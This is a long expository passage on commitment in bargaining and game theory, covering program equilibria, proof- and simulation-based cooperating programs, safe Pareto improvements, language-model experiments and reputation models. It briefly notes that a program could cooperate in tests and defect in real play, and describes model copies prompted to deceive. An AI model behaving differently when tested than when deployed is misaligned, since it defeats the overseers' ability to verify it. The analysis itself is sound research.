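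But a policy of refusing bound opponents' offers is also a commitment, and A must make it before B is bound. If B is already bound, A loses 0.2 by refusing, and B stays bound. Let b₀ be the chance that B ends up bound if A doesn't adopt the policy, and b₁ the chance if A does. Suppose A's only alternative is to stay unbound and accept whatever a bound opponent offers. The policy is then worth 0.5(1 − b₁) to A, and the alternative is worth 0.5(1 − b₀) + 0.2b₀. A does better with the policy if b₁ < 0.6b₀, that is, if the policy reduces the chance of meeting a bound opponent by more than 40%.

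A CDT agent should therefore adopt the policy if it expects to meet many agents that will check its policy before choosing their own, but not if it believes most others have already committed. Defenders of functional decision theory would say that a sensible agent refuses even without a commitment device, and that others will foresee this. That doesn't help a CDT agent, because it will accept 0.2 once B has made its demand unless something prevents it.

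Bargainers also have to decide which demands to refuse. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* makes an exception for a "stone", a player whose behaviour is fixed. If a boulder is rolling towards you and stepping aside won't cause anyone to roll more boulders, you should step aside. This is sensible, but it gives a greedy agent a reason to make itself look like a stone.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

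When two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, flatly refusing unfair offers can leave both without a deal. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a gentler policy for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers an equal split fair. If the proposer offers $3 and keeps $7, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than (5/7) × $7 = $5 and would have done better to offer half. If the proposer keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6.

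*Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, which applies the same idea to voters bargaining with a candidate, subtracts a little more from the probability of acceptance as offers get worse, so a proposer does worse by offering $3 than by offering $4. It contrasts this with the standard causal analysis, in which the responder takes even $1 because it is better than nothing.

In the illustrative model, A would accept 0.2 from a bound opponent with probability just below 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. B would then expect just under 0.5 from being bound, so it would gain nothing by binding itself. If B were already bound, A would expect about 0.125, which is less than the 0.2 from giving in but more than it would get by always refusing. The policy is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of meeting a bound opponent by more than 20%, compared with more than 40% for flat refusal.

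It also limits the damage from honest disagreements. Suppose the first machine proposes to keep 67 of the 100 units of energy because it considers that fair. The second thinks 50 would be fair, so it accepts with a probability just under 75%. About a quarter of such deals would fail, which is a loss but much better than a war.

As with the threat to retaliate one time in six, a CDT agent can't follow this policy just by resolving to roll a die. It could hand the decision to a program that randomises and can't be overruled, and show the program to the proposer in advance.

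The policy also depends on the proposer responding to it. A proposer might have committed, before learning anything about the responder, to keep $7 whatever happens, perhaps hoping that responders would notice and abandon their policy. Then neither side is reacting to the other, and about two deals in seven fail. The policy reduces the losses from such collisions, but the agents still have to settle which of them adapts.

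### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), posted in April 2025, argues that agents need not hurry to commit. Its author imagines agents that learn about one another only by running simulations. Such an agent can take all the time it wants to choose a commitment, provided it finishes before it simulates anyone else. By the time it discovers a threat, it will already have bound itself not to give in, so nobody gains by threatening it.

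Such agents could still make incompatible commitments, and the proposal includes a rule to limit the damage. Suppose each side commits itself to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits itself to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, and a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the percentage that each ends up with, then

x = 49 − ½(51 − x)

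so x is 47, and only 6% of the pie goes to waste. The further destruction is there to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who had asked for only 30%, and it would still get 49% if it was wrong.

The waste grows quickly as the demands become less compatible. If both sides ask for 60% under the same kind of rule, each ends up with 20%, and if both ask for two-thirds, they destroy everything. The two machines with different ideas of fairness would be left with about 33 and 17 units of energy, so half the energy would be lost. The author expects superintelligent agents to predict one another's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps. That is plausible if the agents reason alike, but in Kokotajlo's example the problem arises because they reason differently.

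The author soon became less confident in the argument, because an agent that tries to choose a commitment without looking might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by it. A few days after posting the argument, the author also conceded a potentially fatal flaw involving opponents that have bound themselves to an ultimatum and can no longer negotiate. An agent could resolve never to yield, except to an opponent that bound itself in this way before realising that the agent would make this exception. The exception helps the agent whenever it meets such an opponent. It also seems not to encourage anyone to become one, because it excludes opponents that were influenced by it.

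But if many agents make this exception, the ones that bind themselves before thinking about it will do best, which recreates the original race to commit. The author still thinks the proposal might work, but now only to stop small overlaps from turning into disasters.

A reader of the post replies that refusing the rock's demand can punish an agent's earlier decision to become a rock. If most rocks that make demands used to be greedy agents, others will learn to distrust all of them. This gives a CDT agent a reason to refuse only if its refusal will influence agents that haven't yet turned themselves into rocks. In a single meeting that nobody else will hear about, the CDT agent should take what the rock leaves.

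### A delay before commitments bind

Another approach is to change how the agents commit. A public registry could record when each agent makes a commitment but not make it binding until a fixed time later. Before then, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The second agent to register could make its decision depend on the first agent's, but not the other way round.

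Suppose A and B both register a demand for 0.8, but A registers a second earlier. B can submit the decision "withdraw if A keeps its demand". When the registry opens the decisions, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2. Without the delay, both would have got nothing. B can't make A back down by keeping its own demand, because A can't see B's decision before making its own.

With the registry, the agents still race to commit, since the faster one still gets most of the money. But if each is equally likely to be faster, each expects 0.5, the same as if neither could commit. The delay also gives them time to notice that their commitments conflict, which may not be obvious when the commitments are complicated, and to look for a deal both prefer.

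Commitments can also expire, but then they work less well. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments wear off at random times, and a negotiator whose commitment has worn off can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment has worn off, so there is a wasteful delay rather than a permanent breakdown. The faster the commitments wear off, the more equal the eventual terms.

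A registry works only if agents can't easily bind themselves elsewhere. Suppose B has registered second and expects to get 0.2. If B could visibly and irrevocably bind itself to demand 0.8 by some other means before A submitted its decision, A would withdraw and B would get 0.8. B could therefore gain up to 0.6 by going outside the registry. To deter this, the registry's members would have to commit to imposing a penalty larger than that gain.

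## A prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other

The registry helps because the second bargainer's decision can depend on the first's. Conditional commitments can also solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where an unconditional commitment to cooperate is useless. The payoffs here are the same as for the program that played against its copy: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

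If A visibly binds itself to cooperate, B gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so B defects. A then gets 0, when it would have got 1 without the commitment. In the inequality (q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k, q₁ equals q₀ because B defects either way, and k is 1. But if A binds itself to copy whatever B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates.

Copying works only if B acts first. If both players commit to copying each other, neither has a move to copy. They can avoid this deadlock by making each commitment depend on the text of the other.

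### Tennenholtz's program equilibrium

In *Program equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that receives the other program's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". His solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

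The program has to know its own code to make the comparison. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives every program access to its own source, but points out that one can instead write programs that reproduce their own text. It also assumes that every program halts, or that failing to halt counts as, say, defecting.

Some possible submissions have these payoffs, with A's first:

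| | B submits the identity test | B submits "always defect" | B submits "always cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submits the identity test | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A submits "always defect" | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A submits "always cooperate" | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If B submits the identity test, A gets 2 by submitting the same program. Any other program makes B's program defect, so A can get at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither player can gain by changing only its own program. A pair of programs with this property is a program equilibrium.

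A CDT player has a causal reason to submit the identity test. Player A's choice of program affects what B's program does, because B's program reads A's before acting, even though A's choice doesn't affect which program B submits. By contrast, an agent facing an exact copy of itself can't change what the copy does, so under CDT it should defect.

Let p be the probability that B submits the identity test, and suppose B otherwise submits one of the other two programs in the table. Compared with "always defect", the identity test raises the chance that B cooperates by p, which raises A's expected payoff by 2p. A's program also cooperates in exactly those cases, which lowers A's expected payoff by p. The net gain is p, so A should submit the identity test if doing so costs less than p.

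The submission must be binding. If A could overrule its program at the last moment without B's program detecting this, A, following CDT, would defect to gain the extra 1. B would expect this, and both would be back in the original dilemma.

### The commitment folk theorem

Tennenholtz's construction can support many other outcomes. In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet study games in which players submit commitment devices that respond to one another. They show that every feasible and individually rational set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of acts produces them, perhaps with the help of a shared coin. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their best to hold its payoff down. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that these are also the outcomes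 that players can sustain in repeated games, a result that game theorists call the folk theorem.

To produce one of these outcomes, each player submits a device that plays its part in the outcome if the others have submitted the matching devices, and punishes them if they haven't. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting. So the two players could submit programs that both cooperate if a public coin lands heads, while only B's cooperates if it lands tails. A then gets 2.5 on average and B gets 1. B can't do better by submitting a different program, because A's program would then defect and B would get at most 1.

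The players must therefore agree on which equilibrium to play. Suppose A submits a program under which A would average 2.4 and B 1.2, while B submits one with these payoffs reversed. The programs don't match, so both defect and each player gets 1. The players are bargaining again, this time using programs as their demands, and each may want to publish its program first.

Accepting several deals would make a match more likely, but the other player could then insist on whichever deal it preferred. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, makes a similar point about the collisions in the last section. An AI could drop its demand whenever it found that the other AI had made an incompatible one, but if the other AI foresaw this, it would have reason to demand more.

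In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) simulated populations in which successful programs spread. With eight programs available, the equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, full defection, and one in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. Every population they sampled reached full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% did. This suggests that mutual defection is easy to escape when conditional cooperators are available. But none of the eight programs proposes a division based on a shared coin, so the simulations don't show how players would choose among unequal deals.

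### Programs that look for proofs

Identity tests are fragile because a stray space or a renamed variable can make two programs that behave identically defect against each other. If there were 100 equally natural ways to write the test and the players couldn't consult, each would have an expected payoff of only 1.01. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) report in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that Peters and Szentes criticised this whole approach in 2012 because its programs cooperate only with the exact programs in the equilibrium.

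*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses programs that reason about behaviour. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots might seem certain to defect, since each can prove that the other cooperates only by proving that the other will find a proof about it, and so on. But they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other. The argument then runs as follows:

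1. If P had a proof, both searches would find it, both programs would cooperate, and P would be true.
2. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This version assumes unlimited searches. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that programs with limited searches also cooperate if the limit is high enough. The two programs don't need identical code. If the formal system proves only true statements, a FairBot cooperates only when the other program will too, so no program can exploit it or earn more than 2 against it.

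FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 where the identity test would get 3. Barasz and his co-authors designed PrudentBot, which also checks that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Unconditional cooperators fail this check, so PrudentBot exploits them by defecting.

Proof-based programs can still fail to cooperate with programs that are well disposed towards them. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that defects unless it proves that its opponent will cooperate, and another that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so by symmetry they must do opposite things when they meet. The first program can't be exploited, so it defects, while the second, more generous program cooperates and gets 0.

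### Programs that simulate each other

Proofs about complicated programs are hard to find, and running a program is often easier than reasoning about it. But if each program decides what to do by simulating the other, the simulations never end. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) notes that the program is easy to implement and works even against programs that are difficult to interpret.

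When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the chain ends with probability ε. The probability that it continues beyond n levels is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, and the average number of levels is 1/ε. If ε is 5%, the average is 20, and fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 100. The program at the last level cooperates outright, and each program above it copies the move it simulated, up to the two in the actual game. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, although the program cooperates outright only 5% of the time.

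The random step costs something against a defector. A player who submits "always defect" gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. With ε at 5% this is 1.1, well below the 2 from cooperating. Now suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability x. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, so the player expects

1 − x + 2[ε + (1 − ε)x] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x

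This payoff rises with x as long as ε is below one half, so full cooperation is best. A smaller ε makes defection less profitable, but the simulations take longer. With ε at 1%, a defector gets only 1.02, but the average chain of simulations has 100 levels.

With three players, the simulations may never stop. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 5%, the average is 1.9, so the expected number of simulations at the tenth level is about 613. Di Giovanni and Clifton developed a version that halts with more than two players.

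### Private information

Reading another player's program may not reveal everything that matters. Di Giovanni and Clifton's main example, which they adapt from Slantchev and Tarar, is a territorial dispute. One country offers another a share of the territory and goes to war if the other refuses. Only the second country knows how strong its army is. It could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

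In an illustrative example, the territory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by going to war. The second country would win 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak, and the first country thinks there is a 10% chance that it is strong. A weak country would accept as little as 0.2, while a strong one would need at least 0.6. The first country expects 0.74 if it offers 0.2, allowing for the chance of war, but gets only 0.4 if it offers 0.6. It therefore offers 0.2, and a strong second country goes to war and gets 0.6 on average, while the first country gets 0.2. The second country won't invite the inspectors in if it would lose 0.3 from an attack on the weak point.

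Conditional disclosure solves this. The second country commits to admitting the inspectors only if the first has committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering 0.7 to a strong country. If the second country is strong, it gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the first gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for commitments of this kind. The players can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each of them, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others punished it and told it nothing. An earlier theorem by Forges required that no player gain by lying, because its players couldn't verify one another's claims. In the example, a weak country would claim to be strong to get 0.7 instead of 0.2, but verified disclosure prevents this.

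Their first construction uses identity tests. They then adapt Oesterheld's simulating program to produce nearly the same results, though players may gain slightly by deviating. Both constructions assume that players can withhold information but can't fake it. This assumption is strong for armies, which can hide troops from inspectors or build dummy tanks.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't agree on a fair division may still be able to make their disagreement less harmful. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a term from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) for a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on these changes, and its examples leave each party's demands unchanged.

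In one example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and their programs would set off a doomsday device in response to this conflict. Each AI can instead submit a "renegotiation program" with an extra clause that applies if the demands conflict and the other program has such a clause too. In that case, both AIs still try to seize control, but neither uses the device.

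An agent can also adopt a surrogate goal, which gives others something harmless to threaten. Suppose someone demands 3 from an agent and threatens to destroy property that the agent values at 10. If the agent gives in 80% of the time, it loses 4.4 on average. Suppose it first binds itself to respond to threats against a worthless painting exactly as it would to threats against the property. If the threatener targets the painting instead, it still collects 2.4 on average, but the agent loses only that 2.4. A CDT agent has to bind itself before the threat is made. Once the threat has been made, it would see no reason to pay 3 for a worthless painting, and the threatener would go back to threatening the property.

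Parties may find it hard to agree on an improvement that helps everyone, because they may favour different ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues that gives conditions under which all the parties would choose the same improvement. Under that improvement, no party does worse than it would have by giving in completely to the others' demands.

Making conflict less harmful can also encourage greed. In the illustrative model of the last section, two agents could each try to bind themselves to demand 0.8, and got nothing if both succeeded. If the devices work 70% of the time and both agents randomise, each expects 0.32. Suppose each now gets 0.1 when both succeed. If they tried to commit only as often as before, each would expect 0.356. But trying is now worthwhile if the chance that the other ends up bound is below 75%, up from 60%. Because the devices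 work only 70% of the time, that chance is always below 75%, so both agents always try. Each then expects only 0.304, which is less than the original 0.32.

The agenda anticipates this problem. It argues that agents will join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and it treats the exact form of this condition as an open question.

It also asks whether AI systems might lose the chance to use these improvements. The group expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but worries that an early mistake could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The group plans to test current models for reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, study how AIs could lose the option, and explain the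 risk to AI companies. It is also preparing to hand some of the research to AI assistants, although it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

### Experiments with language models

Programs written by people have often been bad at reading each other. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs did not use that code and played randomly.

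Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88.0% correctly when the researchers hid the names of the strategies and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models made more mistakes about strategies that involve chance, which could be a problem for programs like Oesterheld's.

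The researchers also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponents' code. Each pair of programs played a ten-round game. The models then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs for the next game, for ten games in all. Some copies were told simply to maximise their payoffs, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where that helped.

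The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first game. After that, the models mostly adapted by rewriting their programs between games, and only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In a simulated evolutionary contest based on the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. Since the programs tended to become variants of "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, ordinary reciprocity over ten rounds may explain much of the cooperation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether visible code would produce cooperation in a single round.

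In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini to write and repeatedly improve a program that responds to the other player's visible program. In three coordination games the programs quickly reached the best outcome, but results in a more complicated foraging task were unstable. The players in the coordination games always received equal payoffs, so neither could gain by exploiting the other.

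In Glass's own experiment, players submit strategies in plain English instead of code, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and determines what each would do. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other, the recipient, or keeps it all. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Sharing lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.68 units and raises the recipient's by about 3.43.

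"Mirror", which shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it, came first of the nine strategies. Eight of the nine shared with it. Five shared with the strategy that always shares, and only one with the strategy that never does. This supports the case for conditional commitments, but the result depends on which strategies Glass included and on the model's judgement. For example, when Mirror meets itself, sharing and keeping everything are both consistent with its rule, and the model chose sharing.

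In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues 2026), by contrast, the models saw only a score for how similar the other player was. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ten times at each level of similarity. Six went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often explaining that it couldn't control what the other player did. CDT recommends defecting here for the same reason, but it favours submitting a conditional program in Tennenholtz's game.

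### What the players must be able to verify

In a program game, each player must be able to tell that the code it sees is the code that will run, and that nobody can replace or overrule it afterwards. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, and neither randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

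Cooperation can survive some errors. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other's program passes a check. Let f be the probability that an honest program fails the check, and w the probability that a disguised defector passes it. If both players are honest, each expects 2 − f. A disguised defector facing an honest program expects 1 + 2w. Honesty therefore pays if

2w + f < 1

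If both error rates were 12%, matching o4-mini's best score, an honest player would expect 1.88 and a disguised defector 1.24. But the people who wrote those 239 strategies weren't trying to fool anyone, and someone who was might raise w above one half. A small error does less damage here than in Bagwell's game, because a program responds to what it reads even if its owner is sure what the other player has submitted.

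A program might also have only partial information about which program it is facing. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a program with which they would cooperate under full transparency. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty, rather than 80% confidence, needed full transparency to cooperate.

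A program that can tell a test from the real game can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game, so testing a program is a poor substitute for reading it. Reading has limits too, because no general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave. Lin and colleagues also point out that the millions of parameters in a neural network are far harder to interpret than ordinary code. If a readable program leaves its final decision to such a network, the other player must also be able to predict what the network will do.

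## A monopolist facing a series of entrants: learning who is committed

Most agents can't show others their source code, so people have to judge from an agent's past conduct whether it will keep a commitment. Suppose an agent has made several promises and could be either a committed type, which keeps every promise even when that is against its interests, or an uncommitted type, which keeps a promise only when that is in its interests. The agent's reputation is the probability that others currently assign to its being the committed type.

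### Revising the estimate

Let p be the agent's reputation before it keeps a promise, and r the probability that an uncommitted agent would have kept that promise too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new reputation as

p / (p + (1 − p)r)

Suppose p, the estimated probability that the agent is committed, starts at 0.2 and the agent keeps three promises. If an uncommitted agent would have kept each promise with probability 0.5, p rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³), or about 0.67. If an uncommitted agent would have kept each with probability 0.95, p rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95³), or about 0.23.

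The record is the same in both cases, but its value as evidence depends on r, the chance that an uncommitted agent would have kept each promise. Each kept promise multiplies the odds that the agent is committed by 1/r, which doubles them when r is 0.5 and raises them by about 5% when r is 0.95. A kept promise is therefore evidence of commitment only if an uncommitted agent might have broken it. A borrower who repays $10 the day before asking for $10,000 has given the lender almost no evidence. One promise that an uncommitted agent would have kept only 5% of the time would raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.83, more than the three easier promises did.

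An uncommitted agent that usually keeps its promises can still be safe to deal with for a while. If p is the current probability that the agent is committed, and r is the probability that an uncommitted agent keeps a promise, then the agent keeps its next promise with probability p + (1 − p)r. After three kept promises, this is 0.83 if r is 0.5 and 0.96 if r is 0.95. But if the next promise is the last, and an uncommitted agent would certainly break it, the probabilities fall to 0.67 and 0.23.

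In this model, a single broken promise proves that the agent is uncommitted. If committed agents also fail by accident one time in a hundred, a broken promise is strong evidence but not proof. With r at 0.5, a broken promise after three kept ones would lower the estimated probability that the agent is committed from 66% to about 4%.

### Counting kept promises

A simpler method is to treat the agent like a coin with an unknown bias. If every rate of keeping promises from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset, then after the agent has kept k of n promises, the probability that it keeps the next one is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If it has kept 8 of 10, that probability is 9/12, or 0.75.

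Counting past successes and failures works when the chance of success is the same each time and nobody is choosing the outcome based on who is watching. The stranded traveller's bank order is like this, since it sometimes fails regardless of what he wants. It would be foolish to conclude from one failed order that the next is certain to fail.

Counting kept promises works badly for an agent that chooses when to be honest. After an agent makes and keeps 100 small promises, counting gives a 99% chance that it will keep a promise worth a million dollars. But if an uncommitted agent would also have kept all the small ones, Bayes' rule leaves the probability that the agent is committed at its prior of 0.2. Counting also treats a record of eight small promises kept and two large ones broken the same as one of eight large promises kept and two small ones broken.

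### The chain-store paradox

An agent that knows others are judging it this way may behave well, or ruthlessly, to influence the estimate. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, showed that standard game theory has trouble explaining how this could work. A monopolist has a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different firm decides whether to open a competing shop, having seen everything that happened in the earlier towns. If it enters, the monopolist either gives way and shares the market or fights a price war. The following payoffs are one case of the version in Kreps and Wilson (1982), *Reputation and Imperfect Information*:

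| What happens in a town | Entrant gets | Monopolist gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in, monopolist gives way | 0.5 | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, monopolist fights | −0.5 | −1 |

An entrant stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. Fighting lowers the monopolist's payoff by 1, and each entrant that stays out adds 2. A monopolist who follows CDT should therefore fight if the expected number of entrants this keeps out of the remaining towns is more than one half.

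In the last town, the monopolist has no later entrants to deter, so it would give way to an entrant. The entrant knows this and comes in. In the second-to-last town, fighting can't change what happens in the last, so the monopolist gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 entrants come in and the monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist were instead a machine that automatically fought every entrant, and the entrants could see this, they would all stay out and it would earn 40.

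Selten was disturbed that this reasoning conflicts with plausible behaviour, and thought that explaining how people act would require a theory of limited rationality. In *Lecture 9* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) asks what the 101st of 1,000 entrants should do if the monopolist has fought all 100 before it. According to Selten's argument, it should enter, as confident as the first entrant was that the monopolist will give way. This is because the entrants start out certain that the monopolist is uncommitted, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

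### A one per cent doubt

Kreps and Wilson therefore assume that the entrants see a small chance, say 1%, that the monopolist is tough, meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. An ordinary monopolist then has a reason to imitate a tough one.

We again work backwards. In the last town an ordinary monopolist gives way, so the entrant stays out only if its estimate p that the monopolist is tough exceeds one half. Suppose two towns remain and p is below one half. If an ordinary monopolist always fought in the first of these, a fight would be no evidence of toughness, so the last entrant would come in anyway and the monopolist would gain nothing by fighting. If it always gave way, a fight would prove toughness and keep the last entrant out, so fighting would be worthwhile. In equilibrium it therefore fights with the probability at which a fight raises the last entrant's estimate to exactly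 one half. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a fight, counting both types, is then 2p. The second-to-last entrant stays out if 2p is above one half, which means p is above one quarter.

Each further town halves the threshold again. With n towns left, the entrant stays out if

p > (1/2)ⁿ

With six towns left the threshold is about 1.6%, and with seven it is about 0.8%. An estimate of 1% therefore keeps entrants out while seven or more towns remain.

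With 20 towns, the first 14 entrants stay out and the monopolist earns 28 without a price war. The 15th entrant comes in because the chance of a fight has fallen to 32%. If the monopolist gives way, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and the remaining five entrants come in too. If it fights, the estimated probability that it is committed rises from 1% to about 3%, and the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. An ordinary monopolist expects to gain nothing overall from these last six towns.

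Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result with entrants who are unsure about something different. These entrants allow for a small chance that the monopolist mechanically follows a rule of fighting everyone. One reason Milgrom and Roberts give is that the firm may have had a way to precommit and used it. If some monopolists can precommit and entrants can't tell which, the monopolists that can't precommit also benefit.

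The monopolist can deter entrants who all know that it is ordinary, if they are unsure whether the other entrants know it too. Kreps and Wilson credit this observation to Paul Milgrom. The monopolist may fight one entrant to impress the others, and an entrant who foresees this stays out. Selten's argument requires everyone to know that the monopolist is ordinary, everyone to know that everyone knows it, and so on, which is a lot to assume about real firms.

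This solution works only if the monopolist cares enough about the future. With these payoffs, a monopolist that valued each town's profit at less than a third of the previous town's would give way at the first entry. The result also depends on what the entrants suspect. If they suspected only that the monopolist might be committed to giving way, Selten's conclusion would still hold. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist who chose the entrants' small doubt cleverly enough could get almost any outcome, and say that game theory won't help in choosing it.

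### How many entrants have to be shown

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) largely removes this dependence for a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. Suppose opponents give any positive probability to the player being a type that always follows the course of action it would most like to be committed to, which here is fighting every entrant. A sufficiently patient player then gets almost as much in every equilibrium as it would if it really were committed. This holds even if opponents think the player might be one of many other types.

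Wolitzky gives a short proof. Suppose an ordinary monopolist decides to fight every entrant, and let μ be the probability that entrants currently assign to its being committed to fighting. A committed monopolist fights for certain, so after a fight Bayes' rule turns μ into

μ / (the probability that the entrant assigned to a fight)

If an entrant thought a fight less likely than not, that probability is below one half, so μ more than doubles. But μ can't exceed 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times. More generally, starting from μ₀, the number of entrants who can see a fight to which they gave a probability below q is at most

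log μ₀ / log q

With μ₀ at 0.01 and q at one half, this is about 6.6, so at most six entrants can think a fight less likely than not. Six doublings bring 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%. Even with a prior of one in a million, there could be at most 19 such entrants.

Entrants stay out if they expect a fight, whether the monopolist is committed to fighting or is an ordinary one that reliably fights to protect its reputation. They therefore don't have to become convinced that it is committed, which is why the proof doesn't require working out the exact equilibrium.

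Milgrom and Roberts had found a similar bound in their own model. Suppose an entrant gets 1 from sharing the market, 0 from a price war and at least 0.75 from staying out. If entrants initially assign a probability of one in a thousand to the monopolist being committed to fighting, a monopolist that always fights will face at most four entries. The limit rises to nine if that probability is one in a million, and to 14 if it is one in a billion.

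The argument is weaker when the opponent also plays many times. Wolitzky explains that such an opponent may suspect the player of behaving well only until it is trusted, and the player cannot disprove this by behaving well while it is distrusted. Two equally patient players can even fail to build reputations when both want the same thing. In one of his examples, each gets 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise, and each might be committed to B, yet there are equilibria in which both get almost nothing. When each side wants a reputation for not giving way, as in bargaining, the result can be a war of attrition.

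### What this does to the price of a device

A monopolist with a 1% reputation has less need of a machine that fights automatically. Suppose it can buy one only before the first town, and that every entrant can see it:

| Number of towns | Profit from a 1% reputation | Profit with the machine | Value of the machine | Value if entrants had no doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
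| 20 | 28 | 40 | 12 | 40 |
| 100 | 188 | 200 | 12 | 200 |

Early entrants in a long series stay out with or without the machine, so for them q₁ equals q₀ in the inequality (q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k. The machine is therefore worth buying only for the last six towns. If there are six towns or fewer, the reputation is worthless to an ordinary monopolist, and the machine is worth as much as it would be if nobody had any doubts.

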